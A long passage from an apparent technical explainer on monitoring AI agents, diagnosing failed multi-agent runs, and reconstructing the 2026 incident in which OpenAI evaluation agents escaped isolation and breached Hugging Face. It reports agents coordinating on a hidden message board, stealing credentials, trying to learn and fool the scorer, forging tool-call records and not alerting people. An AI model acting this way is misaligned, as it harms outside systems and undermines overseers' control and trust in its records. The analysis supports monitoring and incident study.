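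OpenAI hasn't published error rates for the layers, but an invented example shows why it might combine them. Suppose that the probes catch 99 of the 100 bad runs in a million and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones. They send about 50,000 runs to the reviewer, and the random sample adds about 47,500, so the reviewer reads about a tenth of all runs. If it catches 90% of the bad runs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it passes on about 89 true alerts and 975 false ones. Roughly 8% of the alerts are real, compared with 0.9% if the reviewer read every run without the probes. This assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the probes'.

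The random sample is mainly a check on the probes. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If they missed 20 bad runs, a 5% sample would contain one of those runs on average, and none about 36% of the time. Sampling might show over time that the probes miss some kind of misbehaviour, but it wouldn't find most of the runs they miss.

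### How well the layered system works

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests staff would have had time to intervene. But OpenAI expanded the system with that incident in mind, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

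A live case in September is better evidence of how quickly the monitoring works. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, and OpenAI's description of the system doesn't give one.

OpenAI also found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. The company had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference. If a second monitor uses a different model from the first, their errors may be more independent, but if it also misses many more bad runs, requiring both to agree will lose real alerts.

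Coverage can matter more than the choice of model. The July incident began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI hadn't switched on these monitors, so their accuracy made no difference. If monitors cover half of bad runs and catch 90% of those, they catch 45% of all bad runs. OpenAI now monitors every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that an outside review of the earlier system found flaws that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored.

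OpenAI doesn't necessarily monitor customers' agents in the same way. It uses an adapted version of the system for some outside use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the software supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which then need enough people to handle them.

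### False alarms and the people who read them

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the single monitor's 90 true and 9,999 false alerts would take 841 hours, or about a month for five people. They would read more than a hundred false alerts for every true one. With only 100 false alerts, one person could do the review in about two days.

Reviewers who get many false alarms may stop reading alerts properly, like people who get too many approval requests. Engineers call this alert fatigue. It can be hard to spot from a reviewer's record, because someone who dismissed all 10,089 alerts unread would be right 99.1% of the time but miss every bad run the monitor had caught.

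False alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all its traffic, Diario TI reports. The system sends urgent alerts at any hour only for the company's most advanced training runs. For other traffic it sends them only during working hours, and for internal Codex traffic it sends none. An agent's run may therefore count as monitored even though nobody will learn of a problem until later. These arrangements are evidence that false alarms burden staff, but they don't measure how often a tired reviewer dismisses a real alert.

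An operator can measure how often reviewers miss faulty runs by adding a few runs with known faults to the queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers dismiss 6 of 20 such runs, they are probably missing real cases too. The test runs need to resemble real ones and be few enough not to add much to the workload.

An alert may not lead to action even if someone reads it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the July incident, about agents using an improvised message board, but that the evaluation continued. An operator should decide in advance who may stop a run and which alerts require stopping it.

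Software can also stop a run. Some critical alerts at OpenAI already pause the affected work automatically, and the company is developing a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A pause gives reviewers time, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. With 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, pausing every flagged run would interrupt 100 runs that had nothing wrong with them. Pausing an agent that drafts reports might only cause a short delay, but pausing one that is halfway through moving a filter between two routers could leave the network in a worse state than either finishing the change or undoing it.

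## Finding the cause of a failed run

Failure attribution means finding the component and the step that caused a run to fail. Without it, the next run may fail in the same way. A component can be one agent in a team or one part of a single agent, such as its planner. Failure attribution is also the most direct test of whether more recorded data gives more understanding, because researchers can vary how much of the record they show for the same failed runs and count the correct diagnoses.

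### The decisive step

Suppose that a team of agents shares the job of freeing up space on the log server, and a run goes like this:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a list of all logs older than 90 days |
| 2 | Finder | Searches for logs older than 9 days by mistake and returns 14 files |
| 3 | Checker | Should compare the list with the 90-day policy, but approves it without reading the dates |
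| 4 | Deleter | Tries to delete the files and gets "permission denied" |
| 5 | Deleter | Switches to the correct account and deletes them |
| 6 | Planner | Reports that 35% of the disk is free |

The mistake happened at step 2, where no tool reported a fault. The only error message appeared at step 4 and was unrelated to the failure. The deleter removed the logs at step 5, but it was working from an approved list.

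Researchers disagree about which step in such a run is decisive. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs, uses the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

i* = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected }

For the log server, i* is 2. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead use the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

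t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

One definition treats a mistake as recoverable while a later component still has the job of catching it. Under this definition, the decisive step is step 3, where the checker failed to catch the mistake. Both answers are useful, since an engineer could repair either agent. But a diagnosis that is right under one definition is wrong under the other, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

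Under either definition, the decisive step can come well before anyone could notice the failure. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example from Who&When. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The benchmark's annotators chose step 16 as the decisive step.

### What fuller traces add

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the record of a run matters for finding why it failed. They ran three systems 380 times on research questions and programming tasks, and kept the 220 runs that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, a fixed team under one coordinating agent, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent, produced 44.

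Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step. They worked independently, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and then checked samples of each other's labels. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even experts with the full trace often chose different steps, so a model may sometimes be marked wrong for an answer that a competent engineer would also have given.

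The researchers then asked GPT-4o to diagnose the runs. The best setup that did not replay anything let the model list the outputs of all steps and open any step to read it in full. They varied what the record contained. "Inputs" are everything a component received before it acted, including its instructions and earlier messages. "Metadata" covers the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code.

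| Record | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A component's output shows what it decided, but an engineer also needs its input to tell whether it reasoned badly or received bad information. In the log-server run, the finder's output is a list of 14 files, and only its input shows that the planner had specified 90 days.

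The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 76%", which is the relative gain in step accuracy from about 17% to 30%. The fuller record therefore raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, or roughly 29 more correct diagnoses in 220 runs. The model still identified the wrong step about 70% of the time.

The component scores look better partly because it is easier to name the component at fault than the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a diagnosis can name the right agent but the wrong step. An engineer who knows only that the finder was at fault would still have to read everything the finder did.

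For the scores in the table, the model was also told the task's correct answer or which tests had failed. Without that information, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. In production, nobody may know the correct answer, but checking operational state can at least show which condition failed.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run, 19% when it came in the middle third and 8% when it came in the first. Most of the system's failures began early, often in the coordinating agent's plan, where a wrong assumption may have no visible effect until much later.

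### Long records and filtering

A fuller record is also longer, which can make the cause of a failure harder to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied failures in which an early error spreads through later steps. On Who&When, they found that accuracy tended to fall as the runs grew longer. The extra text may not be the reason, because a longer run also has more steps to choose from and may be a harder case.

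Their second experiment is better evidence, because it kept the runs the same and changed only how much of each one the model read. They built a filter called DuoTrace, which works in three steps:

1. A small neural network learns what successful runs look like by compressing their steps and reconstructing them.
2. The network does the same with a failed run. Steps that it reconstructs badly, or much worse than the step that called them, get a high score.
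3. The filter keeps the top 20% of steps, together with the step that called each one and the steps it called directly. A language model then diagnoses the run from this extract.

The filter improved all six diagnostic methods the researchers tried, raising accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the right agent and 7.7 for identifying the right step. The best combination found the right step in 50.0% of runs, up from 41.9% without the filter. Keeping the same number of steps at random, or only those with words such as "error", worked less well. Keeping more than 20% of the steps also lowered accuracy.

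This is consistent with the TraceElephant result, because Chen and colleagues added information relevant to the cause, while DuoTrace removed steps that were mostly irrelevant to it. When Zhang and colleagues instead hid a random 20% of the text fields, accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points without the filter and 4.7 points with it. An operator should therefore record widely but give the diagnosing model only the relevant parts of the record.

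DuoTrace looks for unusual steps, so it may also discard a failure that resembles normal behaviour, as the paper acknowledges. The finder's search for logs older than 9 days might look like any other search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, which selects evidence differently. A model first writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy, then tests every step against them and passes the results to a judge. A condition such as "the search must use 90 days" would single out step 2, but only if the model had written it.

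Liao and colleagues try to select evidence by tracing how information passed between steps. Their system, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the earlier steps whose output fed into it. It then works forwards and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate causes, and EMFA then uses a model to judge which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

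On Who&When, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the 126 runs from automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of the 58 runs from a hand-built one. The previous best results were 45.6% and 29.3%, so the improvement on the hand-built team's runs amounts to two more correct diagnoses. Asking a model to read the whole trace scored 15.9% and 5.2%, and picking steps at random scored 19.1% and 4.2%. Following the information therefore helped far more than reading the whole trace. EMFA's step accuracy also held up fairly well on runs of more than 100 steps.

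### Whether newer models do better

Published tests don't settle whether current models find the decisive step much more often than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of the TraceElephant runs to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of runs, less often than GPT-4o had. But Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters by cutting out its middle, which removed part of the inputs that Chen and colleagues had found so important. Without inputs, GPT-4o also scored only 19%.

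Results on Who&When are just as uneven. Zhang and colleagues report a step accuracy of 16.3% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 when each read the trace directly. EMFA worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer open-weight models, though Liao and colleagues may have tailored its instructions to GPT-4o.

Newer models can be very good at finding the cause of a failure when the record contains clear evidence of it. Zhu and Pu also made 216 artificial failures, each with one planted fault, so the correct answers were certain. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the fault's origin 97.2% of the time. The low scores on natural failures may therefore be partly due to ambiguous labels and missing information, as well as weak reasoning.

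### More telemetry in cloud diagnosis

Engineers who run cloud services faced a similar problem before agents existed. A fault in one service can cause alarms in several others, and the loudest alarm may be far from the cause. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested how well language models find such causes, using 300 recorded faults from two cloud applications. The models received alerts drawn from metrics, logs and traces, and could also use a map of how the services and machines depend on one another. The researchers then withheld one kind of alert at a time:

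| Withheld | Main effect on the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy in locating the fault usually fell by 7 to 15 percentage points |
| Logs | Accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points |
| Traces | Accuracy on location and type together often rose, by up to 6 or 7 points |

Without traces, the share of the models' proposed fault routes that were possible on the map was also up to 28 points higher. Riddell and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found that trace alerts led the models to focus on which service had called which and overlook other connections, such as two services on the same failing machine. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy. *TrioXpert* (2025) describes a database timeout in which only 12 of more than 8,000 spans were abnormal.

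The test used six open-weight models that a company could run itself, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and none did the task very well. On the harder application, the best model's top three guesses included the right location and type only 9% of the time. A stronger model might be able to use the traces. Better filtering might also help, since the researchers' software chose which parts of the traces to turn into alerts.

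*MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) found a much smaller effect with a different system. The system scored 51.27 points with logs and metrics and 50.71 with traces added, a difference that could easily be chance. But adding traces to logs alone raised the score from 23.59 to 35.32, so whether another kind of telemetry helps depends on which kinds are already available.

### Identical records with different causes

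Zhu and Pu deliberately caused failures and showed which parts of a run's record identify the cause. In each run, a group of components had to update a particular item, such as a customer's order. The researchers made one of nine components pass on a reference to the wrong item. The reference was valid, so every later step worked and the system updated the wrong item without raising an error. A final check then found the mismatch.

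When the record contained only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, all five models still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. They nearly always picked the step that updated the wrong order, where the damage became visible. Removing only the content of the decisions, meaning which reference each component had chosen, reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Removing the tools' inputs and the changes of state left accuracy the same or improved it for four of the five models.

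In another test, the researchers took pairs of runs with faults in different components and removed information until the two records matched character for character. As with two servers behind a single sensor, no reader could tell the runs apart. The instructions told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. A stricter version also told them to rule out alternative causes before answering. The table shows how often they named a single cause anyway, on the pairs with the most information left:

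| Model | Standard instructions | Told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

A confident diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the record contains enough information for one. The stricter instructions also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that did have enough evidence, 34.0%, up from 24.3%. An operator can test a diagnosing model the same way, by removing the crucial field from a few solved cases and checking whether the model still names a cause.

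### Replaying a run with a change

Even a complete record may not settle which event caused a failure. In the log-server trace, the finder's wrong number, the checker's approval and the "permission denied" message were among the events before the deletion at step 5. The trace shows their order, but not what would have happened if one of them had been different. An engineer can find out by changing one and rerunning the steps after it.

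*DoVer* (2025) turns each suspected cause into an edit, such as a corrected message from one agent to another, and checks whether the edit changes the outcome. This requires a way to return to the middle of a run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one method:

1. The software restarts the system from its original starting state.
2. Whenever the system makes a call, the software compares it with the recorded call. If they match, it returns the recorded result instead of making the call again. If they don't, the replay stops.
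3. At the chosen step, the software applies the change.
4. From then on, the models and tools run live, because the recorded results may no longer fit.

For an agent that deletes files, the live part has to run on a restored copy of the server.

Chen and colleagues tested whether replay improves diagnosis. Their system used the trace to propose up to three suspected steps and predicted what each would have produced without the mistake. It then replayed the run, steered the suspected step away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps went as predicted. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but component accuracy barely changed.

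The gain may be small because the replays stopped after three steps. They could show that the run had improved locally, but not that it would have succeeded, as the definition of a decisive step requires. The researchers stopped early because later steps vary by chance and because many failures came from the system's design, so a run might still fail after a good correction. EMFA's final check is even weaker evidence, because a model only predicts how the corrected run would go and nothing is actually rerun.

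Replay also needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing was fixed. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed runs in seven configurations, once with a suspect step corrected and once with it unchanged. Correcting the step rescued clearly more runs in four of the seven. In one of the others, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without the correction, and correcting the step brought no clear extra benefit. If each replay has a 42% chance of success regardless of the fix, an engineer who tries three useless fixes, with one replay for each, has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one appear to work.

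The useful quantity is the difference between the two success rates:

effect = P(success | step changed) − P(success | step unchanged)

If 15 of 20 changed replays succeed and 8 of 20 unchanged ones do, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points. A large effect shows that the change can make the run succeed, but the step may not be the only cause of the failure, because correcting either the finder or the checker alone could have saved the logs.

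### A fully recorded microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested what researchers can learn from a complete recording. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods, such as looking for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen.

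The methods found many patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which its engineers already understood. Intervening on the chip wasn't enough by itself to explain how it works. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. No part of the chip is specific to that game, though. Each transistor performs a tiny general operation that the game happens to need.

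One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers designed it, it runs in step with a clock, and a single broken part can stop it, whereas brains evolved, learn and often keep working after damage. Another is that three games are a very narrow range of behaviour, and that better methods or more careful experiments might have recovered more of the chip's structure. The study shows only that these methods failed on this chip, so complete data may still be useful.

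The comparison with agent traces is also weak because a trace contains readable instructions, named tools and stated goals, so an engineer starts with much of the knowledge that Jonas and Kording's methods had to recover from scratch. The comparison is closer for a language model's activations, which are also large sets of unlabeled numbers. But the warning about interventions applies to replay too. If a run succeeds after someone adds "check every date twice" to the finder's instructions, the missing sentence didn't necessarily cause the failure. The addition may have compensated for an ambiguous request from the planner.

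### A procedure for diagnosis

An engineer can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest. For the missing logs, the work might go as follows:

1. **Fix the outcome.** State which condition failed, using the state of the server instead of the agent's report: "At 02:00, 14 logs younger than 90 days no longer existed." Otherwise the engineer may end up explaining the harmless "permission denied" message.
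2. **List rival causes.** Do this before reading the whole trace, so that the first suspicious step doesn't end the search. The finder may have searched the wrong range, the files may have carried wrong dates, or another program may have deleted them.
3. **Find the record that separates them.** Work out what each cause would have left behind, and look for that:

| Possible cause | Record that would support it |
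|---|---|
| Wrong search range | The finder's command contains 9 instead of 90 |
| Wrong dates on the files | The command is correct, but the list saved before the run gives old dates for recent logs |
| Another program | The operating system's events show a deletion by a process outside the agent's family tree |

If the record is missing, the cause stays unknown unless a replay can reveal it. The operator should start keeping that record for future runs.

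4. **Replay.** Restore a copy of the server and run the rest of the task 20 times with the finder's list corrected and 20 times with the original list. Suppose that the logs survive in 19 of the corrected runs and 3 of the unchanged ones. The wrong list then explains most of the failures, and the three exceptions suggest that the checker sometimes reads the dates.
5. **Confirm.** Correct the finder itself and test it on new tasks, with the same conditions on the state of the server. Include tasks that used to succeed, since a correction can break them. *MASIF* measures this separately, as the share of successful runs that still succeed after a change.

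The checker also needs fixing, even if correcting the finder would have prevented this failure. It approved a list without reading the dates, and the next wrong list may come from a different mistake.

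## Reconstructing the agent incidents of 2026

An engineer can diagnose a failed run only after someone has noticed the failure. In several incidents of 2026, agents got into systems they had no permission to use, and the companies that ran them may not have known for days, weeks or months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
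| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| Breaches that Anthropic disclosed | From April | July at the latest | July |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | September at the latest | Confirmation came in September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access in August, six to eleven weeks after it happened, depending on the day. The government heard 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay but couldn't have shortened the second, because OpenAI already knew by then. For the Anthropic and Gemini cases, the dates give only an upper limit on how long each company took to find out, since a company may know about an incident long before it says so.

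An incident may be discovered late because the record is missing, because nobody read it, because someone read it and drew the wrong conclusion, or because the affected party had the decisive evidence. The dates of the Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini cases fit all four explanations. To choose between them, an investigator would have to know when each record was made, who first opened it and whether an earlier alert had pointed to it. These details can be established for much of the Hugging Face case, because both companies and a team of outside investigators have published detailed accounts.

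### Warnings before the intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the benchmark without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

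People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before July:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | They traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run needn't stop |
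| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal server that supplies software packages | They found that agents had taken over the server, shut it down and replaced it |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours |

On 27 June, the responders identified the source of the alert correctly but misjudged how serious it was. A hacking test naturally sets off alarms about hacking, which may have made this one easier to dismiss. On 5 July, they found the damage to the server and fixed the flaw that had given agents control of it. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board, even though on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

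Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and that several signals together revealed the attack. The company had shut the agents out by the end of 13 July. The disclosure, published three days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't know which model the system used.

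On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came two days later. It concerned a separate incident, in which agents in later runs had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same account on the outside service, which strengthened the link because the matching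 credentials alone might have had another explanation.

Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but not who was running it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them with the intrusion. The link was discovered nine days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with that account.

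The four possible causes of a late discovery therefore apply to this case as follows:

| Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missing records | Most transcripts lack a small part of the run, but what survived was enough to reconstruct the attack |
| Records nobody read | The agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning didn't cover these evaluations |
| Records read wrongly | Staff allowed the run to continue on 27 June, and evaluations restarted on 7 July with the message board still unknown to the leaders in charge |
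| Evidence from the affected party | Hugging Face supplied the replaced credentials, the server address and the shared account |

OpenAI knows to the minute when the agents made their first outside connection after the restart, so some record of it must exist. Its report doesn't say whether any alert rule covered that record at the time. The connection may have gone unnoticed because no rule existed, because a rule failed or because nobody followed up.

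### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

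The team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. It worked as follows:

1. **Rebuild the messages.** The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files. Joined together, they gave roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.
2. **Collect the transcripts.** OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way would exaggerate the share of agents that took part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen because the agent had used the message board. That made about 1,300 in all.
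3. **Estimate the times.** The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The team worked out when each action took place and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
4. **Search with models.** Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol classified the records and picked out passages for the researchers to read.
5. **Test for gaps.** The team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

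People couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in total. The models' work used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

That analysis contained mistakes. One analysing agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

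GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They are less sure of these conclusions than of those about simpler incidents that people can check by hand.

The records weren't fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different tool call from the one that ran. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The team thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different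 logs, but neither report explains the difference.

Hugging Face also used language models for its own reconstruction. It first tried hosted models, but they refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's evidence from an attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters. An organisation should therefore choose and test a model for such work before it needs one.

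The resulting list, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that the list came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. This is why it starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems. It includes only the actions the company could recover. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of these actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday.

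### What the agents were after

The published accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face says it believes the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

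Their explanation starts with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its version of the benchmark. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. After that, a stolen answer would have been of little use to them.

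But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They set out to learn how to fool that check and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

To estimate how common each motive was, the team had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures are good evidence that the agents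 wanted information about the scorer, but weaker evidence that they wanted it more than solutions.

The two sides may disagree partly because they had different records. Downloading a private set of test data looks the same in a server log whether the agent wants the answers or clues about the scoring. Hugging Face had a record of actions, whereas Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' written reasoning. Such reasoning can be incomplete, but these agents wrote openly about cheating. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to Hugging Face's account softened its wording about answer keys.

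Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

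### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI limited the outside team's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The company's response was also out of scope, so the team couldn't assess why staff let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI's report is the only public source on that decision.

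OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and wants laws to require this if companies won't agree. The objection is fair about OpenAI's response, which the company has an obvious interest in presenting well. It is weaker about what the agents did, because the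 team received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and tested them for gaps.

METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own review found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards.

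### Changes to monitoring

Besides extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluations, OpenAI lists these changes in its technical report: new sensors on individual machines, a common minimum level of monitoring for accounts and networks, decoys that should trigger an alert if an agent touches them, and automated tests of whether the alarms work. Many were still in progress in August.

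Staff had the right information on 27 June and let the run continue, so more sensors wouldn't have prevented that mistake. Two other changes address it more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to stop a run. It is building tools to halt all evaluations of one type at once.

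The rule will work only if the alert is rated severe enough. OpenAI gives the breach of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert. The June scanning might not have qualified on its own, but the agents' use of the message board should now be a reason to escalate.

After the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

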